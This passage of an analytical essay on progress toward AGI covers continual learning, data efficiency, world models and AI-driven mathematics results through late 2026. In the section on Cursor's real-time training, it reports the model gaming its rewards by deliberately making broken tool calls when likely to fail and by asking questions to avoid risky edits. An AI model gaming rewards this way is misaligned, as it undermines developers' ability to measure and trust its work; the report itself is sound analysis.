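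The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she listed is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, held that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum.

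Dreyfus was largely right about the research he was criticizing. Programs of the 1960s and 1970s used handwritten rules and did impressive things in tiny artificial worlds, such as a table with a few blocks on it. Adding more rules didn't turn them into anything like today's models, which required a breakthrough and came from a different method.

But the fallacy shows only that progress doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. It gives no reason to think that a particular method will fall short. The monkey comparison works because we know why climbing trees can't get a monkey to the moon. To apply it to language models, a sceptic has to say what the obstacle is and how we would recognize it. The old programs had a visible problem in that success in one small world didn't carry over to the next. Language models have this problem far less. A single model writes software, answers medical questions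 and plays unfamiliar games, and GPT-3 already handled many tasks for which it had no special training.

In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet says that rapid improvement on the third version would be real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within months. By his own standard, the models have moved closer to AGI, although this doesn't show that the same methods will get them there.

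The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, and plans to release it in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. Faisal calls the target an "invention gap". Low scores at launch would reveal little, for the same reason as before, and even less if most people also find the tasks hard. A model's improvement on the tasks would be more informative if its developers finished training it before the format became public.

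## Abilities that may need a new method: learning on the job, learning from little data and modelling the world

Three missing abilities are often cited as possible obstacles to artificial general intelligence: continual learning, sample efficiency (how few examples a learner needs to become competent), and a model of the world good enough to plan with. If one of them does need a breakthrough, the effect on progress will depend largely on how much other work has to wait for it.

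### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A language model stores all its knowledge in the same adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on something new changes the weights, and nothing in the basic method protects what they already encode, so the model can lose old knowledge very quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

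*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of a model's forgetting during new training to tokens that never appear in the new data. When an English-speaking model is trained on Korean text, each step makes the Korean token that came next more probable and every other token less so. English words never come next, so every step pushes their probability down. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, a standard training algorithm, rescales each one by its usual size, so small pushes in a consistent direction become full-sized changes. A one-line correction to the algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, without harming the new learning. In one Korean test, adding replay, which mixes old training data in with the new, raised this to about 80%.

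That is an incremental fix for a problem people often call fundamental. Replay, which needs old data, is another. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) rates access to old data as the most reliable remedy so far, but outsiders often can't get it.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how much a model forgets when it learns one thing at a time. They taught a small model twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, then tested it on the first nineteen. Some questions only required the model to repeat a fact, while others required it to use one, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated each fact in the same words, and 46% when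 training had used 24 varied examples per fact.

Whether a model retained a fact depended on how it was trained on later ones. An early fact was about equally likely to survive training on ten later facts whether the model had learned it from repetition or from variety, but the survival rate rose from about 8% to 46% when the later facts came in varied form. Forgotten facts also left traces. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating it typically kept 69% of the probability boost it had gained in training (measured on a logarithmic scale).

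Better training data therefore helps a great deal, but the model could still use fewer than half of the last twenty facts it had been taught, which would be unacceptable in an employee. Putting the fact in the prompt instead gave 91%, though the marking was more lenient.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay from May 2026, argues that they do. Companies already train models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a study that found more forgetting in larger models. Both could be right, since a model that knows more has more to forget. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who is otherwise sceptical of language models, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI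 Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

According to the essay from May 2026, the bigger weakness is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may even improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow.

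### Long contexts and written notes

Companies mostly avoid forgetting by not changing the model's weights. A model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it reads before it answers. Transformer reports that several models have windows of one to two million tokens. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over six months of eight-hour working days, that comes to about two million words, or a little under three million tokens, so everything a new employee hears and reads at work in that time would nearly fit. But those words leave out everything the employee saw and did, and models tend to do worse as the window fills up.

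The alternative is to store notes and retrieve the relevant ones. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with simulated bank customers. The agent had to find the bank's rules among some 700 documents, and a program checked whether it had left the customer's records in the right state. Each of 97 tasks came up four times. After every conversation the agent wrote itself a rule, and if it had failed, it was first shown the correct sequence of actions. Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The rate for Mistral Large, an open model, rose to 2.6 times its original level, and the model solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had always failed without memory.

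Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and their test favours it. The agent met the same tasks again, so the results show that it can remember a corrected case but give much less evidence about whether it became better at banking. Memory couldn't help on the first attempt, so the averages imply that Sonnet succeeded in only about 45% of its later ones. Many of its failures came after it had seen exactly what it should have done.

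Each model also improved when it read the other's notes. This gives the notes one advantage over human experience, because a bank clerk can't hand six months of practice to a colleague in a file.

*When Memories Get Good* argues that this route needs no theoretical breakthrough, because newer models are getting better at using notes and ignoring irrelevant ones. Seth Herd's view that memory needs only improvement implies the same. But progress is uneven. In the summer of 2026, *Coasean economics of agent swarms* complained that the memory feature led Claude to end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how the question related to the user's job search.

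### Patel's objection and what companies have shipped

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that notes can't replace learning. He imagined a teacher who sends each saxophone student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student to play from. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel's editors improved by noticing many small things about his audience, and he doubted that a text summary could include them all. Even in programming, he had seen Claude Code undo an optimization they had worked out together, because its summary had left out the reason for it.

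He therefore expected that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Models would do many subtasks fairly well, but they couldn't build up the context that makes someone useful as an employee. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The saxophone is a somewhat unfair example, because people don't learn motor skills from text either. Office work depends much more on facts and rules that somebody can write down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that models usually fail for reasons other than being unable to learn on the job. In software engineering, they couldn't match a person given three hours, which is too short a time for learning on the job to matter much. He also thinks the difference between models and people is one of degree. People notice that something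 went well or badly and adjust, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning if they judged their own work more reliably and learned more from each attempt.

Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic about timing. Transformer quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

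With the year nearly over, Douglas looks wrong if he meant lasting learning in the weights, and at best partly right if learning through notes counts. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called "dreaming". The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes a background job that reads an agent's notes and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new set of notes. The model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits agent memory with cutting first-pass errors by 97% at the Japanese company Rakuten, but this is a customer's result on a product page, so it deserves caution.

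Cursor, which makes programming software, keeps training its model after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' reactions into rewards, uses them to update the model, checks it for new faults, and releases the result as often as every five hours. The measured gains were small. About 2.3% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and about 3.1% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply.

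The model also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. Later it began avoiding risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected the rewards in both cases.

Cursor's method is a rapid series of training runs, each pooling billions of tokens from many users. It can teach the model what programmers in general like, but not yet how a particular firm works, although Cursor is exploring that. In his reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, had expected something similar, with weekly and then daily training on real work, in a clumsy form by early 2027 and a better one within months. Cursor reached that frequency earlier than he expected, but only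 for one narrow product.

Google has published more ambitious designs. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a network into parts that change at different speeds. It did well in Google's tests of language and long-text retrieval, but the engineer Gabe Goodhart says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that it hasn't solved forgetting.

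Goodhart also points out that customers trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) similarly argues that changing a model's weights is costly, because safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights and any change puts them in doubt. This obstacle may explain part of the delay, and a better learning algorithm wouldn't remove it.

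In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. The first part has held up fairly well. He has since shortened his AI timelines, but in June 2026 he still thought that what models learn on the job had to get back into their weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a store of past experience can't keep growing with every user, and that people generalize better because they compress what they learn.

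### Learning from little data

Even a model that updated its weights every night would learn poorly on the job if it needed ten thousand examples of each lesson. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In the podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour reaches about 200 million words by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

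| Training tokens | Ratio to 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel's "close to a million fold" is therefore near the top of his range. A word is usually slightly more than one token, but that barely changes the comparison.

One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel answers that the human genome is only about three gigabytes, far too small to hold the terabytes of weights in a leading model. Even that figure is too high, since three billion DNA letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. He suspects that evolution instead gave us a very good learning method.

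Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that this raises their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio to between 100 and 10,000 for a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens. But people born blind or deaf receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent.

Larger models also learn more from each token, so perhaps scale will close the gap. Here the mathematics is on Patel's side. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to a model's prediction error:

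L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of either can remove. They estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between N and D, A/N^α is β/α, or about 0.82, times B/D^β. An infinitely large model would remove the A term. The B term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 before the error returned to its old value, so D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, and both figures are far smaller than 50,000.

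This is a strong argument against relying on size alone, but it is weaker evidence that the gap needs a breakthrough, because the formula describes one way of training on one kind of data. O'Neill and colleagues' model learned much more from a fact when another model had first rewritten it in 24 ways, and rewriting data is an incremental fix.

The ratio is also an uneven comparison, because a model's training has to cover law, chemistry, Portuguese and many other subjects, more than any one person learns. Patel's best answer is that models still need far more teaching than people do to learn a new skill after that broad training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, but companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides for each new skill they want a pretrained model to learn. A teenager learns to drive in about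 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as practice.

For many purposes the inefficiency doesn't matter, as Patel accepts. Training is a one-off cost, and every copy of the model shares the result. If a model trains on 100 trillion tokens and a billion people use it, it has trained on 100,000 tokens per user, about as many words as a person takes in over two or three days. A company can afford very inefficient training when it teaches a model something that millions of customers want.

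That argument is strongest for common tasks. Only one firm needs to know how its own accounts department works, and there may be few examples to learn from. Patel adds that nobody can replay the founding of a business or a court case thousands of times to find out which decision made the difference. A learner doing such work has to learn a lot from limited experience.

It is then better to compare how much a model learns within a session, and models do far better by that standard. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Similarly, when Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved once he had rewritten some of them. But the model lost that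 understanding when the session ended, so a model that learns quickly in its context still needs a way to keep what it learns.

### World models and planning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, thinks the main thing language models lack is a world model. He means an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. An agent with a good world model can test a plan in simulation instead of learning from real-world mistakes, so it should also need less data to learn.

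LeCun argues that text is too poor a source for such a model. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount of text in a large model's training data. Patel's point about people born blind counts against the idea that vision is essential, but it doesn't refute LeCun, because blind children still learn about objects by touching and moving them.

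In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a system with separate parts for perception, prediction, memory, judging outcomes and choosing actions. Its centre is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a summary instead:

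1. An encoder E turns the current observation x into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. A predictor P takes that list and a proposed action a, and predicts the list for the next observation, y.
3. Training reduces the distance between the prediction P(E(x), a) and the actual result E(y).

Training needs an extra rule to stop the encoder from giving the same list for everything, which would make every prediction perfect without the system learning anything. Once trained, the system plans by predicting the outcomes of many sequences of actions and choosing the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

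Meta tested the idea in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Without further training, it controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. It needed very little robot data to do this, which supports LeCun's claim about efficiency. But picking up a cup is a simple task, the system took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and the researchers had to give it pictures of intermediate goals.

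LeCun and colleagues followed this in March 2026 with LeWorldModel, which has only about 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It avoids the trap with one extra rule and plans up to 48 times as fast as systems built on large pretrained models. The method has become easier to train, but LeWorldModel works on small control tasks, so it is still unclear whether the method scales to general intelligence.

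Language models do learn some structure of this kind. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model chose moves that were legal in that position. The model had therefore learned a representation of the board and was using it to choose moves.

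Such pictures can be badly flawed. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. As with the altered mathematics problems, the fault did not show in the model's results until the task changed.

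The newest models can get around this by writing a world model as text, which LeCun's argument tends to leave out. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself rules that amount to a world model because they predict what each action will do. Written rules suit small, exact worlds, but Astra's weakness at intuitive questions about images suggests that they would be much less useful in a crowded kitchen. If LeCun is right, his argument probably applies first to physical and visual work.

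### Whether one missing ability blocks the rest

The ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues is one way to see how much a missing ability matters. They adapted tests from a standard psychological theory of human abilities and gave each ability 10 points, so a score of 100 would mean AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
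| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Most of the gaps narrowed in two and a half years, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this gap perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 and a zero for memory would have a kind of amnesia that the total would not show.

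The total can hide a weakness because it is an arithmetic mean, so high scores on other abilities can make up for a low one. If a system scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.9 + 0)/10 = 0.81, which sounds close to AGI. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, prefers measures that lower the score when abilities are uneven. Using an almost identical set of scores, he gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58% and a geometric mean of 16%. The geometric mean would be zero if he didn't replace each zero score with one in a million. That number is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. One in a thousand would give about 31%, and one in a billion about 8%. His preferred measure, which averages over a range of stricter and more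 lenient means, gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

He also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. I calculate from his scores that its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. If the geometric mean is the better guide, even a mediocre fix for memory would improve a model more than perfecting everything that models already do well.

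A missing ability blocks only the tasks that need it, so neither mean is right in general. Long-term memory matters little for an hour of programming but a great deal for managing a client over a year. Models could therefore produce important mathematics while still being unable to learn from last week's work. AGI has to cover both kinds of task, so the zero rules it out, but the other abilities still have value.

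The score of zero also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its tools. The memory questions include recalling an address from earlier in the day and summarizing a draft that the user shared yesterday. A model with searchable notes could plausibly answer both. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and searches as contortions that disguise a weakness, while Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, tools included. If tools count, Anthropic's notes have already raised the score, though probably not far, since other questions test whether the system applies corrections consistently and without a reminder.

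Demis Hassabis takes these gaps seriously and still expects AGI soon. In April 2026 he listed continual learning and memory among the problems researchers still had to solve. By October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he expected AGI within two to three years. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as a person, in which case models could help find whatever method they are missing.

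## Tasks that can be checked and tasks that cannot

A model that needs far more examples than a person can still become very good at a task if practice is cheap. Practice is cheapest when a program can check the results, because a company can then run millions of training attempts without paying anyone to read them. The checker is also useful after training. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 50 attempts. If you have to read every attempt yourself, you'll probably give up. With a reliable checker, you can run 200 attempts, discard the failures unread, and have a 98% chance of at least one solution.

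80,000 Hours reports that METR and others think the best single predictor of which abilities will improve fastest is feedback density, or how often a model gets a signal of whether it is making progress. Models get these signals often in programming but rarely when running a company.

### Why checking is not enough

Operating a computer through its screen seems to break this rule. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return is easy, yet Dwarkesh Patel observed in June 2026 that models were improving at such work much more slowly than at code or mathematics. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, he explains the difference by arguing that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

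A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with one feature missing, but can't have them all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would notice the bots and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but this has taken a lot of labour. Patel expects fast progress on computer use once models can build accurate imitations themselves. He accepts that there are other causes of the slow progress so far, including a shortage of good visual training data, so it doesn't prove that a lack of repetition was the cause.

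There is a good statistical reason to think this distinction matters. By the usual standards, you need about 1,600 attempts with each method to tell one that works 55% of the time from one that works 50% of the time. A company can run that many attempts at a short programming task in an afternoon, but nobody can open 1,600 cafés under the same conditions to test a business plan.

A task can be checkable without being repeatable, or the other way round:

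| Task | Automatic check | Many attempts from the same start |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a feature to software that has tests | Yes | Yes |
| Buying something on a website | Yes | Only on a copy of the site |
| Making an animation for a client | No, people judge it | Yes |
| Testing a theory in physics | Yes, by experiment | Often slow and expensive |
| Running a shop | Partly, through its profits | No |

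Messy tasks therefore pose two problems. If the only thing missing is a way to check the results, developers can pay experts to grade attempts, or train a model to grade them. If nobody can repeat the task, a better grader helps much less, and the model has to learn from a few attempts, which is where models are weakest compared with people.

### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

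Mathematics is the strongest case for existing methods because it allows both checking and repetition. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematics also has open problems, and Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that solving one is the easiest way to show that you have done something both new and interesting.

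The first prominent result was about a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

You can do better by changing the scale. In a large grid, 12 points lie exactly 5 steps from any given point. Four lie straight along the axes, and the other eight exist because 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid until 5 steps make one unit, you get about 6n pairs. Some distances arise in even more ways, and by choosing the distance to suit the number of points, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

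In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements that do. For infinitely many values of n, they have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more equal distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but were surprised that the tools had anything to do with distances between points.

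OpenAI hadn't built the model for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, which was one of the Erdős problems in an evaluation. According to 80,000 Hours, the model used no mathematical software. It laid out the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, tried them in turn and dropped them until one was left, then worked on that one until it succeeded.

People had missed the answer for understandable reasons. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few were trying to disprove it. The method came from a distant branch of the subject and was very laborious. One mathematician had started on this case but decided the time was better spent elsewhere.

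All the ingredients were already in the literature, so the theory that models fill in templates could explain this result, but only if templates can be abstract enough to connect two fields that specialists had kept apart for 80 years. With templates that abstract, the theory would no longer predict much about what models can't do. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture.

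### From one result to hundreds

In August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten more open problems, in fields from group theory to sphere packing. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems, and had solved none of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million award.

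That changed a month later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related, easier problem. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes itself. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean. Few other kinds of work would let 10,000 agents make so many attempts at once without damaging anything or needing supervision.

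On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most results took a single prompt and an average of about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

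The most famous of these results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859. It says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spread. The October paper proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). If the full hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly x^(1/2). When x is 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

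The full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with an internal version of Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that the proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Alpöge writes in a letter, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

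*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tries to count the famous problems that AI had helped to resolve by early December. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 and well above the earlier single-year record of four.

The figures don't support the common argument, used to play down these results, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. In djbinder's wider list of 300 problems, they were about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

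### Ord's objection that mathematics is more than proof

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Toby Ord argued that even fully automating proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics untouched. Machines took over calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra after that, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. He thinks choosing which questions to ask and founding new fields are likewise higher-level work than proof.

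Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. There are about 10¹¹⁸ possible lines of 80 symbols from an alphabet of 30. A machine that settled a million statements a second until the last stars burned out, in roughly 10¹⁴ years, would get through about 3 × 10²⁷, which is fewer than the number of 19-symbol strings. So a machine that can recognize a good question also needs a way to find one while examining almost none of the bad ones.

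Ord also compares how much information is in a question and its answer. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit, so the question already contains the rest of the complete statement that the two make together. For the 80-symbol line, that is about 392 of 393 bits. This argument is weaker, because a line of gibberish has as many bits as the Riemann hypothesis, and the one missing bit of the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years to find.

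His examples of new fields are more persuasive. Probability theory, geometry in more than three dimensions and fractals each let people ask questions that nobody could have formulated before. He thinks you could have explained the basic ideas of the new geometries to Euclid in an afternoon, but people took two thousand years to think of them.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI will ever do these things, but he gives a reason to expect slow progress. Nobody has a good test for whether a question is worth asking, so developers have neither a benchmark nor a reward to train on. On this account, choosing which questions to ask is a messy task within mathematics.

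Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts the observation but takes it as evidence of how much AI can do. If Ord is right, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. Patel adds that these abilities matter less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a method works.

Patel's reply is a good answer to how much AI will change the world, but it doesn't answer Ord on whether AI can do everything a mathematician does, which AGI as most people define it has to include. The later results haven't tested Ord's claim directly either, because people chose the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October run, and a person chose the Riemann hypothesis and the first approach to it.

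But proving things and asking questions may not be so separate. Writing a 199-page proof, the length of OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function, requires inventing many intermediate claims and deciding which are worth proving. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a trick from his own work had turned up in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the full proof contains one or the other. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest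 challenge* (2026) that the October paper mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with, but that the full proof looked completely different at first glance. Mathematicians are still working out what the full proof contains, and Alpöge's role makes it harder to credit any new idea in it to Claude alone.

Proof checkers also have a limit that supports Ord. They can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to decide whether it proves the intended statement. On the website Left to Solve, volunteers lend their AI agents to work on open problems, and by the end of November the site listed 2,616 as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some agents had produced valid proofs of the wrong statement because somebody had mistranslated the problem into Lean.

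Some mathematicians object to the emphasis on solved problems. Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse*, calls them a proxy for what really matters, new understanding. That is a reasonable criticism of how OpenAI released its papers, but an odd one to make of the models' ability, since mathematicians have long used the same proxy to judge one another.

### Sceptical predictions that failed

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". This was a fair description of the models he had seen, but Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, judges that it was obsolete by May. Litt seems to have changed his mind quickly. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), he calls the unit distance result the first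 by an AI working alone that excited him for its own sake.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said in July that he was a little surprised models hadn't achieved more in mathematics and that the renaissance he had once expected hadn't come, but it came within three months. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that expert forecasters put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

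These results refute the claims that language models can only rearrange known solutions and that research mathematics would need a different kind of system. Models built with existing methods produced them, using more training, more computing power and many agents working together. The results don't refute Sotala's expectation that progress would stay concentrated where computers can check the answers. Tao had also made a much better forecast in December 2025, when he told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, including some high-profile ones.

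### Freelance projects and simulated jobs

The tests of messier work vary widely in how closely they resemble a job. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, is one of the tidiest. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, such as estate agents and financial advisers, wrote well-specified computer tasks from their own fields, and graders compared a model's work with a professional's. At first, the best models won about 40% of the comparisons. 80,000 Hours reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The original graders were people and the later ones were AI models, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. But AI graders also preferred the human answers less often than they had a year earlier, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

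The Remote Labor Index is closer to a job because it uses real freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 of them for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), in areas such as animation, architecture and game development. A model gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

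This is the best recent evidence that progress isn't confined to work a program can check, because a person has to judge whether an animation is good enough. But a developer can give the same brief to a thousand agents, and the requirements don't change halfway through.

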